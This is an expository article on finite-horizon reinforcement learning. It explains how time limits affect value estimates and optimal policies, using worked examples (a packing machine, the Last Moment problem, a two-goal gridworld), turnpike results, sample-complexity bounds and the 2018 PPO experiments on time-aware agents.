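# Time-aware policies and end-of-episode behaviour in finite-horizon reinforcement learning

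## What is a time limit, and when is it part of the task?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program usually practises in episodes, acting for a while and then starting again when the simulator resets. Some episodes end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over or a player winning a game. Others end in a timeout, which happens when the episode reaches its time limit, a fixed number of steps after which it stops regardless of what is happening. The limit can also be set in seconds or, for a language model, in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

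A known end changes what it makes sense to do, because nothing after it counts towards the score. A football team that is a goal down with a minute left can sensibly send its goalkeeper forward, but this would be a poor tactic in the first half. Whether a learning program should change its behaviour as the end approaches depends on what the limit is for. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) separated two cases that experimenters had tended to treat as one. In the first, the task is to do as well as possible within a fixed period. In the second, the task has no fixed length, and the experimenter cuts practice into short pieces only because that makes learning easier. The two cases require different calculations when time runs out.

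### States, actions and policies

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a machine that packs crates, choosing normal or overdrive every hour. At normal speed, the machine packs one crate and stays intact. In overdrive, it packs three crates and then breaks for good.

The controller is the agent and the machine is its environment. The state is the machine's condition, intact or broken. The action is the chosen speed, and the reward is the number of crates packed in that hour. A policy is a rule that, for each state, either picks an action or gives a probability to each possible action. For example, "always run at normal speed" is a policy.

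Such a problem is usually formalised as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next, so knowing the earlier history would add nothing. The packing machine satisfies this condition as described. If overdrive broke only machines that had already been running hot, "intact" would not be enough to describe the state, which would also have to include the temperature. Whether the condition holds depends on how the states are defined, and adding the missing information is often enough to meet it.

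### Two ways to add up reward

The agent's objective is the return, a sum of the rewards still to come. In its most common form the sum never ends:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $i$ is how many steps after $R_{t+1}$ a reward arrives, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor ($0 \le \gamma < 1$), which gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a machine that runs at normal speed forever has a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$.

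The discount keeps the sum finite. Without it, a machine that packs a crate every hour and one that packs a crate every second hour would both have an infinite return, so the formula could not rank them. With rewards no larger than 1 and $\gamma$ below 1, the return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The standard name for this quantity, used in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), is the effective horizon, because it is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still carry weight.

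When the episode stops at step $T$, the sum stops there too:

$$G_{t:T} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^{i}\, R_{t+1+i}$$

This sum has only $T-t$ terms, so it stays finite even with $\gamma = 1, where every crate counts the same no matter when the machine packs it. The infinite sum allows $\gamma = 1$ only when the task is sure to end on its own. Pardo and colleagues note that many practitioners still keep $\gamma$ below 1 in the finite case to give near rewards priority. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the resulting systematic tilt towards the short term discounting bias, and gives its absence as a reason to prefer the undiscounted finite sum for tasks with a known endpoint or a fixed duration.

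The choice between these objectives can change which action is best. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates this with a small maze in which three routes eventually give rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step, with longer waits for the larger rewards. Over a horizon of five steps, the total rewards are 6, 0 and 0, so the first route is best. Over an infinite horizon with a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average reward.

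### Learning from a guess

Most learning methods estimate a value function, written $v_\pi(s)$: the return to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. One way to estimate it is to run many episodes to the end and average the returns that followed each state. Another is bootstrapping, which updates the estimate for a state from the estimate for the state that comes after it. Suppose the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives reward $r$. The learner forms a target

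$$y = r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$$

where the hat marks an estimate, and shifts $\hat v(s)$ a small part of the way towards $y$. For an intact machine at normal speed with $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate 10 is already right: the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10$, which is 10 again, and the update changes nothing.

This recipe needs a value for whatever comes next, which causes difficulty at the last step of an episode. If the machine has just broken, nothing comes next, so the target is $r$ alone. If time runs out while the machine still works, the right target depends on which of the two kinds of limit applies.

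### When the task ends at T

A match that ends at the final whistle has a limit of the first kind, and so does a task with a fixed budget of actions. Kaelbling and colleagues discuss a gambler who has a fixed number of pulls to divide among several slot machines. The longer the game, the more useful it is to try unfamiliar machines early on. The packing machine has such a limit if it is due to be scrapped after a three-hour shift.

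The timeout is then as much a fact about the environment as a breakdown is, and "intact" has stopped being an adequate state. An intact machine with three hours left has another hour of packing after this one. An intact machine with one hour left has the scrapyard. Since the two have different futures, the Markov condition fails unless the state includes the remaining time, $T-t$. Pardo and colleagues picture the complete problem as a stack of $T$ copies of the original decision process, one for each step. Every action moves the agent on to the next copy, and after the last there is only an end state. The value function accordingly takes the remaining time as a second input, and the target becomes

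$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, timeouts included} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At normal speed, still with $\gamma = 0.9$, an intact machine is worth 1 with an hour left, $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$ with two hours left, and 2.71 with three. The best action also depends on the time left. Two hours at normal speed followed by one in overdrive pack five crates, while three hours at normal speed pack three. Backward induction finds the better plan by choosing the last action first and then working back. An agent is time-aware if its input includes the remaining time or something from which it can be worked out. An agent without this input has to assign the same value to an intact machine at every hour of the shift, which makes both its value estimates and its choices worse.

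### When the limit only resets training

Other tasks have no natural end, and the experimenter imposes a limit so that the agent meets a wider range of situations. Pardo and colleagues built one in which a simulated ball pushes a cube to a target, whereupon the target jumps somewhere else, and so on indefinitely. They reset training every 50 steps, enough in most cases to reach one target, and then tested the agent over 1,000. The objective here is the endless return, and a reset hides part of it from the learner without making that part worthless. If $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that can happen when the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$ at step $t$, then

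$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_{t:T}\right] + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(S_T)\right]$$

that is, the rewards collected before the reset plus the discounted value of the state in which the reset found things. For the packing machine with resets every three hours this comes to $2.71 + 0.729 \times 10 = 10$, as it should. Partial-episode bootstrapping is the name Pardo and colleagues gave to the method that keeps the second term: the target is $r$ alone only when the environment itself ends the episode, and $r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$ at every other step, timeouts included. Leaving the term out can be costly. If the learner treats each three-hour reset as a true ending, a third of its updates at normal speed have the target 1 and the rest have $1 + 0.9\,\hat v$, so the estimate settles at 2.5 instead of 10. Overdrive brings in 3. The learner would conclude that it should wreck a machine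 that could have run for ever. In the experiments of Pardo and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot trained with partial-episode bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. The method does rely on a decent estimate for the states where the resets fall, which is why they advise starting episodes from widely varied positions.

Whether a time limit is part of the task depends on the purpose of whoever set the task, not on anything inside the simulator. Pardo and colleagues used the same hopping robot for both cases, once in a task lasting a fixed number of steps and once to learn to hop indefinitely, and the best policies for the two differ. A common notational habit makes this distinction easy to miss. To apply the infinite sum of rewards to episodes that stop, textbooks treat any ending as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves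 and where the reward is always zero. This is correct for a machine that has broken, but for a training reset it wrongly assumes that a machine in perfect order could earn no reward after the reset.

### An old idea that benchmarks left out

Mathematicians and control engineers already knew all of this. In dynamic programming, the family of methods that goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the early 1950s, the problem statement includes the length of the horizon, and the solution is a separate rule for each step. Chen and colleagues still define the finite-horizon problem this way, with one value function and one policy rule per step and no discount. They also let the rewards and the probabilities of the next state vary from step to step.

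In reinforcement learning, Kaelbling and colleagues also put the finite-horizon model first in their list of objectives and called it the easiest to think about. They said that an agent's policy may change as its remaining lifetime shrinks, and that a system with a hard deadline belongs under this model. One drawback they gave is that the length of the agent's life is often not known in advance. But they attributed the popularity of the discounted infinite-horizon model mainly to its more tractable mathematics. If the environment doesn't change over time, that model needs only a single value function and a stationary policy, which treats a state the same way at every step.

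In *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, Harada (1997) returned to the finite-horizon case. Harada observed that adding the time to the state and running an ordinary infinite-horizon algorithm works, but is inefficient because the algorithm doesn't use what is already known about the problem's structure. In the packing example, an hour at normal speed reveals the same thing about the machine whether it is the first hour or the last, but an algorithm that treats "intact, hour one" and "intact, hour three" as unrelated states has to learn it twice. Another paper from the period, *A Learning Rate Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Finite-Horizon*, defined a finite-horizon version of Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method that estimates a value for each action in each state.

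Neither seems to have had much effect on how people set up experiments. Two decades later, Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had largely overlooked the importance of the remaining time, including in the design of its popular benchmarks, although it was well established in dynamic programming and optimal control. They examined 19 simulated control tasks from a widely used collection. All but one stopped at 1,000 steps, and by default the learner received the timeout as though the environment had ended the episode, with no indication of how much time was left. This was a problem whether or not the time limit was part of the task, because an agent meant to do its best in 1,000 steps could not tell how many remained, and one meant to walk indefinitely learned to expect no reward after the timeout.

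*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the advice about resets as standard practice for learners that reuse data from earlier policies, which bootstrap at time limits but not at true endings. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with the same bias differently, by letting training episodes run past the nominal limit $T$ to a later limit, $T^{\text{ext}}$. The method chooses $T^{\text{ext}}$ so that the most the cut-off rewards could still add, $r_{\max}\,\gamma^{T^{\text{ext}}-T}/(1-\gamma)$, falls below a preset tolerance. Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single step can bring. For the packing machine, with a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of three crates, episodes must run 76 extra hours to bring this bound below a hundredth of a crate.

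## Why does the best action depend on the time left?

Every action brings an immediate reward and leads to a new state, from which the agent collects all later rewards. The value of that state depends on how many steps remain.

Backward induction turns this observation into a calculation. Let $V_h(s)$ be the largest total reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ with $h$ steps left, without a discount. With no steps left there is nothing to collect, so $V_0(s) = 0$ in every state. With one step left, the best action is simply the one with the largest immediate reward. With more steps left, the agent should compare the actions by their immediate reward plus the average value of the state they lead to, and the previous round of the calculation has already supplied those values:

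$$V_h(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h-1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. A discounted version multiplies the sum by $\gamma$. When the packing machine has one hour left, normal speed packs one crate and overdrive packs three, so $V_1(\text{intact}) = 3$. With two hours left, normal speed is worth $1 + 3 = 4$, while overdrive is still worth 3 because it breaks the machine, which then packs nothing. With three hours left, normal speed is worth $1 + 4 = 5$, the total of the best plan in the previous section.

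### One rule for each remaining step

The calculation produces a separate rule for each value of $h$, giving the best action in every state. A policy is optimal exactly when its action always maximises the right-hand side for the current state and number of steps left (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018, *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*). If two actions tie, either will do. The rule for one step left can differ from the rule for fifty, so the optimal policy is in general non-stationary.

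No plan has a higher expected total reward than the backward-induction policy, even if it remembers the whole episode or sometimes acts at random. At the last step of any plan, only one reward is still to come, and its expected size depends only on the current state and action. Replacing the plan's last action with the best action in that state therefore cannot lower the expected total. With two steps left, the expected reward still to come is the next reward plus $V_1$ of the next state, which again depends only on the current state and action, so the same replacement works. After $T$ rounds of replacement, the original plan has become the backward-induction policy, and its expected total has never fallen. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems*, prove their own policy optimal in this way for an agent that extracts energy from a stream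 of quantum systems.

An agent that knows the current state and the remaining time can act optimally by following a deterministic rule that depends only on those two things. Remembering the past doesn't help, because under the Markov condition the past affects the future only through the current state. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the value of a random choice is an average of the actions' values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

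### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues devised a small task that isolates the effect of the time left. It has two states, A and B, and the agent starts in A. The agent can stay in A for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of $-1$. The episode ends after $T$ steps.

With $h$ steps left, B is worth $-h$. A jump from A earns 1 and leaves $h-1$ steps in the trap, so it is worth $1 - (h-1) = 2 - h$. Staying earns nothing now and keeps $V_{h-1}(A)$ available. Starting from $V_0(A) = 0$, the recursion gives:

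| Steps left, $h$ | Value of staying in A | Value of jumping, $2-h$ | Best action | $V_h(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | jump | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | stay | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | stay | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | stay | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | −8 | stay | 1 |

The optimal policy waits for $T-1$ steps and then jumps, which earns a total reward of 1 whatever the length of the episode. State A stays the same throughout, and only the total penalty for entering the trap changes, because a later jump leaves fewer steps to spend there.

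An agent that cannot tell how many steps are left has to treat A the same way every time. Pardo and colleagues observe that such an agent cannot master the task for any $T$ above 1, and that the best it can do is stay put and score 0. There is one small exception, at $T = 2$, if the agent may act at random. If it tosses a fair coin at each step in A, it has a one-in-four chance of staying first and jumping second, which scores 1. Every other outcome scores 0, so its average score is a quarter. From $T = 3$ onwards, the losses from early jumps outweigh the gain, and any chance of jumping makes the average negative. Acting at random never helps an agent that knows how many steps are left.

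### What the calculation costs

Each round of the recursion goes through every state, every action and every possible next state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, $T$ rounds take about $T S^2 A$ multiplications. For 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, this comes to 4,000, whereas an exhaustive search would have to compare $2^{200}$ deterministic policies. This reduction makes the energy problem of Huang and colleagues manageable, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the stream, while the running time of their algorithm grows only linearly.

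The recursion's work grows in proportion to $T$, which is manageable when $T$ is a few thousand. But a horizon of a million takes only seven digits to write and requires a million rounds, and each extra digit multiplies the work by ten. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noticed in 1987 that the recursion takes time exponential in the length of the problem's description, and left open whether a faster method exists. Balaji and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in digits, which means that every problem solvable in exponential time can be converted into this one. No algorithm can therefore answer it in polynomial time for all cases. Their result also makes it very unlikely that the full schedule of rules always has a short description that is easy to evaluate, even in a small environment with fixed dynamics.

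### Putting the clock into the state

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a stationary policy, which makes a non-stationary one awkward to work with. We can fix this by treating the stack of copies from the previous section as a single decision process. Its states are pairs $(s, h)$, where $s$ is a state of the original process and $h$ is the number of steps left. An action in $(s, h)$ leads to $(s', h-1)$ with the original reward and probability, and every pair with $h = 0$ is terminal.

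In the Last Moment problem with $T = 4$, the two states become eight state-time pairs plus the endings. "Jump in $(A,1)$; stay in $(A,2)$, $(A,3)$ and $(A,4)$" is now a stationary policy, because it prescribes one action for each state of the enlarged problem. The agent's behaviour does not change. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, use elapsed time $t$ and write the equivalence as $V((t,s)) = V_t(s)$, with matching identities for the policy and action values. They add that memory grows in proportion to the horizon whether time is part of the state or a separate index. Elapsed time is sufficient if the time limit is fixed, as Pardo and colleagues note, but remaining time also works when the limit varies.

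In the enlarged problem, $h$ only falls, so an agent can visit each pair at most once in an episode. One backward sweep therefore computes every value exactly, whereas algorithms for endless problems revisit the same states until the values stop changing. Chen and Allen note that a better action in a recurring state of an endless problem helps each time the agent returns, but a better action in one pair of the enlarged problem helps at most once per episode and raises the values of only that pair and the pairs before it.

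### When the clock stops mattering

In some tasks the remaining time never affects the choice. The number of steps left, $h$, enters the recursion only through $V_{h-1}$, the value of the next state. If the expected value of the next state is the same for every action, the best action is always the one with the largest immediate reward.

In the quantum example, a source emits one system after another. A hidden coin, which flips with a fixed probability at each step, determines which of two quantum states each system is in. The agent chooses how to extract energy from each system, and the amount it obtains also gives it information about the coin. At the last step, it should choose the method with the highest expected yield. One step earlier, it is often better to accept a lower yield in exchange for a more informative result. Huang and colleagues identify three settings in which the time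 left makes no difference. In one, the coin flips half the time, so knowing its current side doesn't help predict the next. In the other two, the emitted states are either perfectly distinguishable or identical, so the choice of method cannot affect what the agent will know. In all three settings, the greedy choice is best at every step.

More often, the time left affects the best action only near the end. In the Last Moment problem, the best action is the same for every $h$ from 2 upwards. This pattern is called the turnpike property, after the toll roads, because the best route for a long journey joins the fast road early and leaves it only near the destination. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) describes the version for systems that move continuously, where the optimal path stays close to the best steady state for most of the time and departs from it only near the start and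 the end. In a Markov decision process, the property applies to the decision rule rather than the path. The agent may need some time to reach its usual states, but it can follow the long-run rule from the outset if enough steps are left.

Shapiro proved the turnpike theorem for Markov decision processes in 1968, in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Then there is a number $K$ such that, whenever more than $K$ steps remain, every action that is best for the finite horizon is also best for the infinite one. The smallest such $K$ is called the turnpike integer. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a modern proof that the theorem holds for any terminal value. So if a state has only one best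 action in the long run, that action is also best when enough steps remain, whatever the terminal values are.

The proof is short. Let $V_\infty$ be the optimal value for the infinite horizon, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any inferior action falls short of the best one in its state. Each additional step shrinks the largest difference between $V_h$ and $V_\infty$ by at least the factor $\gamma$. Once that difference is below $\Delta/2$, it can make an inferior action look better by less than $\Delta/2$ and the best action look worse by less than $\Delta/2$, so the two cannot change places. If $M$ is the largest size of $V_\infty$ in any state and the terminal value is zero, it is enough that

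$$\gamma^{K} M < \Delta/2$$

For the Last Moment problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, staying forever is worth 0, jumping is worth $1 - 9 = -8$, and the trap is worth $-10$. So $\Delta = 8$, $M = 10$, and the inequality first holds at $K = 9$. The true turnpike integer is 1, so a bound of this kind is safe but can be very loose.

### How slowly the choice can settle

If $\Delta$ is small, the best first action may take a long time to settle. Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, constructed a simple case. The agent can take a lump sum now and receive nothing afterwards, or take nothing now and receive 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the endless income is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, so over an infinite horizon it beats any lump sum below 9. With $h$ steps left, however, the income is worth only $9(1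 - 0.9^{h-1})$. The horizon at which it overtakes the lump sum depends on how close the two are:

| Lump sum | Steps left at which the income becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| 8 | 22 |
| 8.9 | 44 |
| 8.99 | 66 |
| 8.999 | 88 |

There is no upper limit, since the lump sum can be arbitrarily close to 9. The effective horizon is 10 in every row, so it is a poor guide to when the agent can safely ignore the time left. The loss from a wrong choice does shrink as the delay grows. An agent that wrongly takes a lump sum of 8.999 with a very long horizon loses at most a thousandth of a point.

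A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. With a lump sum of 8, the two options tie at $\gamma = 8/9$, or about 0.8889. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the income is better when at least 22 steps remain, but at $\gamma = 0.889$ it needs at least 59. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that in all but exceptional problems, the turnpike integer grows without limit near particular discount factors. The paper presents this as a warning to planners who use a rolling horizon, which means solving a finite problem, carrying out only the first action and then solving again from the new state. A slight error in estimating the discount factor may lead them to choose a horizon that is far too short.

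If two actions are tied for best over an infinite horizon, the theorem guarantees only that the best finite-horizon action is one of them. Which one is best may still depend on the number of steps left, no matter how large that number is.

Without a discount, the proof no longer works, because the values usually grow with every added step and never converge. Piunovskiy proves a replacement under the extra condition that the gain from one more step, $V_{h+1}(s) - V_h(s)$, becomes the same in every state as $h$ increases. Then, far from the end, every optimal decision rule also achieves the highest long-run average reward. The condition can fail if the process is periodic. In a retelling of one of Piunovskiy's examples, a worker chooses between two jobs and may start a new one as long as the time left has not fallen below zero, even if the job will run past the end of the shift. Job X takes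 2 minutes and pays 2. Job Y pays 2.1 and takes 2 minutes four times in five, but 3 minutes otherwise. X pays more per minute, 1 against about 0.95. Yet Y is the better choice whenever the number of minutes left is odd, because there is a spare minute that 2-minute jobs cannot use, and the worker can take one 3-minute job without starting fewer jobs in total. The best choice therefore depends on whether the time left is odd or even, however long the shift is.

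### What a separate rule for each step costs in data

All of this assumes that the agent knows the rewards and probabilities. A learner has to estimate the probabilities from experience, and having $T$ rules to learn might seem to require $T$ times as much of it. Chen and colleagues give the relevant bounds for finite-horizon and discounted problems. They consider a learner with a simulator that it can query for any state, action and step, and that returns a randomly drawn next state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the aim is a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed in the worst case is

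$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ (discounted)} \qquad\qquad \frac{SA\,T^4}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ (finite horizon)}$$

With 20 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 100 and a tolerance of 10 points, the finite-horizon formula gives 100 million queries. The discounted formula with the same effective horizon, $\gamma = 0.99$, gives 1 million.

A simple method achieves the finite-horizon figure. The learner counts how often each next state occurred, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities and runs backward induction. It needs about $T^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each combination of state, action and step, which matches the discounted case with $T$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The total has a fourth factor of $T$ because there are $SAT$ combinations instead of $SA$. Chen and colleagues attribute the extra factor to their assumption that the probabilities may differ from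 one step to the next, so an observation at step 3 cannot be used to estimate the probabilities at step 4.

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that no method can avoid this factor under that assumption. Their proof uses an environment in which the agent begins in a waiting state and decides when to leave. After leaving, it picks an action that sends it to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives none. The two states are equally likely, except that one particular action at one particular step makes the good state slightly more likely. Rewards begin only after the last possible step for leaving, so the agent loses no rewarded steps by waiting and gets no clue about when to leave.

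The size of the bound follows from counting. The good state pays out something on the order of $T$ in total, so an improvement of $\varepsilon/T$ in the odds is worth about $\varepsilon$. Detecting a bias that small takes on the order of $T^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, just as it takes many tosses to expose a slightly unfair coin. There are about $SAT$ combinations of place, action and moment to test, and each attempt uses up an episode. The total is $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, each of $T$ steps. If the probabilities are the same at every step, attempts made at different moments all bear on the same odds, and only $SA$ combinations remain:

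| | Same probabilities at every step | Probabilities may differ by step |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | $SAT^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Single steps needed | $SAT^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAT^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

The extra factor therefore comes from allowing the environment to change during the episode. A policy that changes with the time left does not add this factor by itself. The packing machine needs a different speed in its last hour, but it works the same way all day, so one set of estimated probabilities can be used in every round of the recursion. An ordinary algorithm run on the enlarged state does not reuse the estimates in this way, which was Harada's objection.

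## What goes wrong when the agent cannot see the clock?

A controller that observes only that the packing machine is intact cannot distinguish the first hour of a three-hour shift from the last, although each calls for a different speed. This is state aliasing, in which two situations that call for different values or actions look identical to the agent. A decision process is partially observable when the agent's input leaves out part of the state. Pardo and colleagues point out that hiding the remaining time is enough to make a time-limited task partially observable, even if the agent observes everything else perfectly.

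Leaving out a single variable can lower the best score any policy can reach. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) proves this with a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1 and two actions, each suited to one value. An agent that observes the variable always picks the suitable action, but one that doesn't has to behave the same way in both cases, so it will sometimes be wrong.

Hiding the time from the agent can also harm learning even when the best policy does not depend on it, because this distorts the value estimates the agent learns from.

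### A deadline that looks like bad luck

To an agent that cannot see the clock, a timeout seems to end the episode at random. Suppose the controller runs the machine at normal speed for the whole shift and learns by bootstrapping with a discount factor of 0.9. The target in the last hour conflicts with the targets in the other two, and the controller's single estimate for "intact" settles at 2.5, as it does when a learner wrongly treats training resets as true endings.

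The correct values for the three hours average 1.87, so 2.5 is too high even as an average. It would be exactly right if the machine had a one-in-three chance of stopping after every hour, however long it had already run. Such a machine would also last three hours on average, but it would sometimes last ten. Because the controller bootstraps without a clock, it has learned the value for this random stopping time instead of for the fixed three hours it actually faces.

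The apparent chance of stopping also depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for the whole episode. One in every $T$ of its steps there ends in a timeout, so the chance appears to be $1/T$. If the agent always leaves at once, it never experiences a timeout in that state and the chance appears to be zero. The same happens with the packing machine. If the controller chooses its speed by tossing a coin, the machine is always intact at the start of the first hour, half the time at the start of the second and a quarter of the time at the start of the third. One in seven of the hours that begin with an intact machine is therefore a last hour, compared with one in three at constant normal speed. The learner's estimates change whenever its policy changes, even though the machine and the length of the shift stay the same.

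### How value leaks to places out of reach

Pardo and colleagues built a small task, the Two-Goal Gridworld, in which these errors produce a bad policy. An agent moves around a grid with a prize of 50 in the top right corner and 20 in the bottom left. Each move gives a reward of -1, and staying put gives 0. Each episode starts in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a prize or after three steps. They trained the agent by Q-learning, with random actions and a discount factor of 0.99.

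With a separate table of estimates for each time step, the agent learned to go to the closest prize if it had enough time and to stay put otherwise. Without the clock, it learned to head for the closest prize even when it could not get there in time.

The estimates can be worked out by hand. From a cell next to the large prize, the winning move is worth $50 - 1 = 49$ at any time. From a cell further away, about a third of the moves are the last of their episode and have the target $-1$. The rest also count the discounted value of the best neighbouring cell, $s'$:

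$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(-1 + 0.99 \max_{s'} v(s')\big) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66 \max_{s'} v(s')$$

Ignoring the small prize, this gives the following values:

| Steps to the large prize | Correct value with three steps left | Value learned without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.4 |

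The learned values are too low where the agent can reach the prize and too high where it cannot. The overestimates come from bootstrapping. A cell three steps from the prize is valuable at the start of an episode, when there is just enough time to reach it. An agent that arrives there from the cell behind has at most two steps left, which is too few, but the update credits the move with the same value. The overestimate at four steps then raises the value of the cell five steps away, and so on. On these figures, this stops at eight steps, where the penalty for moving exceeds the value passed back. An agent that sets off from four steps away receives three movement penalties and does not reach the prize.

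The best policy here does not require a clock. An agent that starts within three steps of a prize and walks straight to it always has enough time left, so "go if a prize is within three steps, otherwise stay" is optimal. This rule depends only on position, so the agent without a clock could have followed it, but its learning method led it to a worse one.

### What complete returns do not fix

A learner can avoid the leak by waiting until the episode is over and using the rewards that followed each action. An episode that starts four steps from a prize never reaches it, so the average return for setting off is negative and the learner learns to stay. Pardo and colleagues make this point about Monte Carlo methods, which learn from complete returns, and add that these methods still cannot find the best policy when the right action depends on the time.

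Their Last Moment problem, where the agent should wait until the final step and then jump, is an example. A jump with $h$ steps left returns $2-h$. If the agent tries jumping equally often at each step of a ten-step episode, the average return of a jump is $-3.5$. Jumping at the final step returns 1, but it has only a tenth of the weight in that average. Every return is accurate, but the learner cannot sort them by the time left.

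The previous section stated that such an agent can do no better than stay put, except when $T = 2$. To check this, suppose the agent jumps with probability $p$ at each step it spends in the starting state, and let $J_T(p)$ be its average total reward in an episode of $T$ steps. It either jumps at once, for a total of $2-T$, or stays and faces an episode one step shorter:

$$J_T(p) = p\,(2-T) + (1-p)\,J_{T-1}(p), \qquad J_0(p) = 0$$

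This gives $J_1 = p$, $J_2 = p(1-p)$ and $J_3 = -p^2(2-p)$. The maximum of $J_2$ is $1/4$, at $p = 1/2$, while $J_3$ is negative for every $p > 0$. In longer episodes $2-T$ is also negative, so any chance of jumping makes the average negative.

Acting at random helps more in other tasks. Without a clock, the controller of the three-hour packing machine gets three crates if it always uses the same speed, whichever speed that is. If it instead chooses overdrive with a probability of about 0.39 each hour, it gets 3.53 on average, because it sometimes happens to use overdrive only in the last hour. With a clock, it gets five. The earlier proof that acting at random never helps assumed that the agent knew both the state and the remaining time.

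### The control experiments of 2018

To test whether this matters in larger problems, Pardo and colleagues ran Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, on the 19 simulated control tasks mentioned earlier. PPO trains a policy together with a value function, which it uses to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. One version received only the usual observations, while the other also received the remaining time, scaled to between $-1$ and 1. They trained each version on every task with the same 10 random seeds, both with a discount factor of 0.99 and without discounting.

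With a discount factor of 0.99, the time-aware and standard versions often improved together at first, and then the standard one levelled off, as happened with a simulated two-legged walker and a humanoid. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to timeouts becoming more common as the agent improves. A beginner falls over long before the time limit, so it rarely experiences a timeout. As more episodes last the full 1,000 steps, the standard learner starts to get different returns from states that look alike. With no discount, the standard version often diverged drastically. In a hopping robot task, it ended up standing still to collect the small bonus for not falling.

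The values learned in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, show why the discount matters. Each step with the pole upright earns 1. If the agent never drops the pole and there is no discount, the correct value with $h$ steps left is $h$, which falls linearly from 1,000 to 0 over the episode. With a discount of 0.99, the correct value is $100(1 - 0.99^h)$, which stays above 99 until about 458 steps remain and then drops faster and faster. The time-aware agent learned both curves accurately, while the standard agent slowly learned a constant. With the discount, the correct values average about 90 over the episode, so a constant of 90 is off by only about 10 for the first half. Without the discount, the average is about 500, and a constant of 500 is off by 500 at either end.

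Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) encountered the same problem in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, while studying noise in a family of methods that includes PPO. These methods subtract an estimate of a state's value from the return that followed, so that learning depends only on the difference between the two. Several recent papers had reported gains from more elaborate estimates that also took the action into account. Tucker and colleagues found that errors in the ordinary value estimate added far more noise than the elaborate versions could remove. Many of the benchmark tasks also had a finite horizon, which most value functions ignored. Changing the value function to account for the horizon improved performance by more than the action-dependent estimates did. An agent can therefore benefit from a clock during training even if its policy does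 not use it.

### Old experience with the wrong endings

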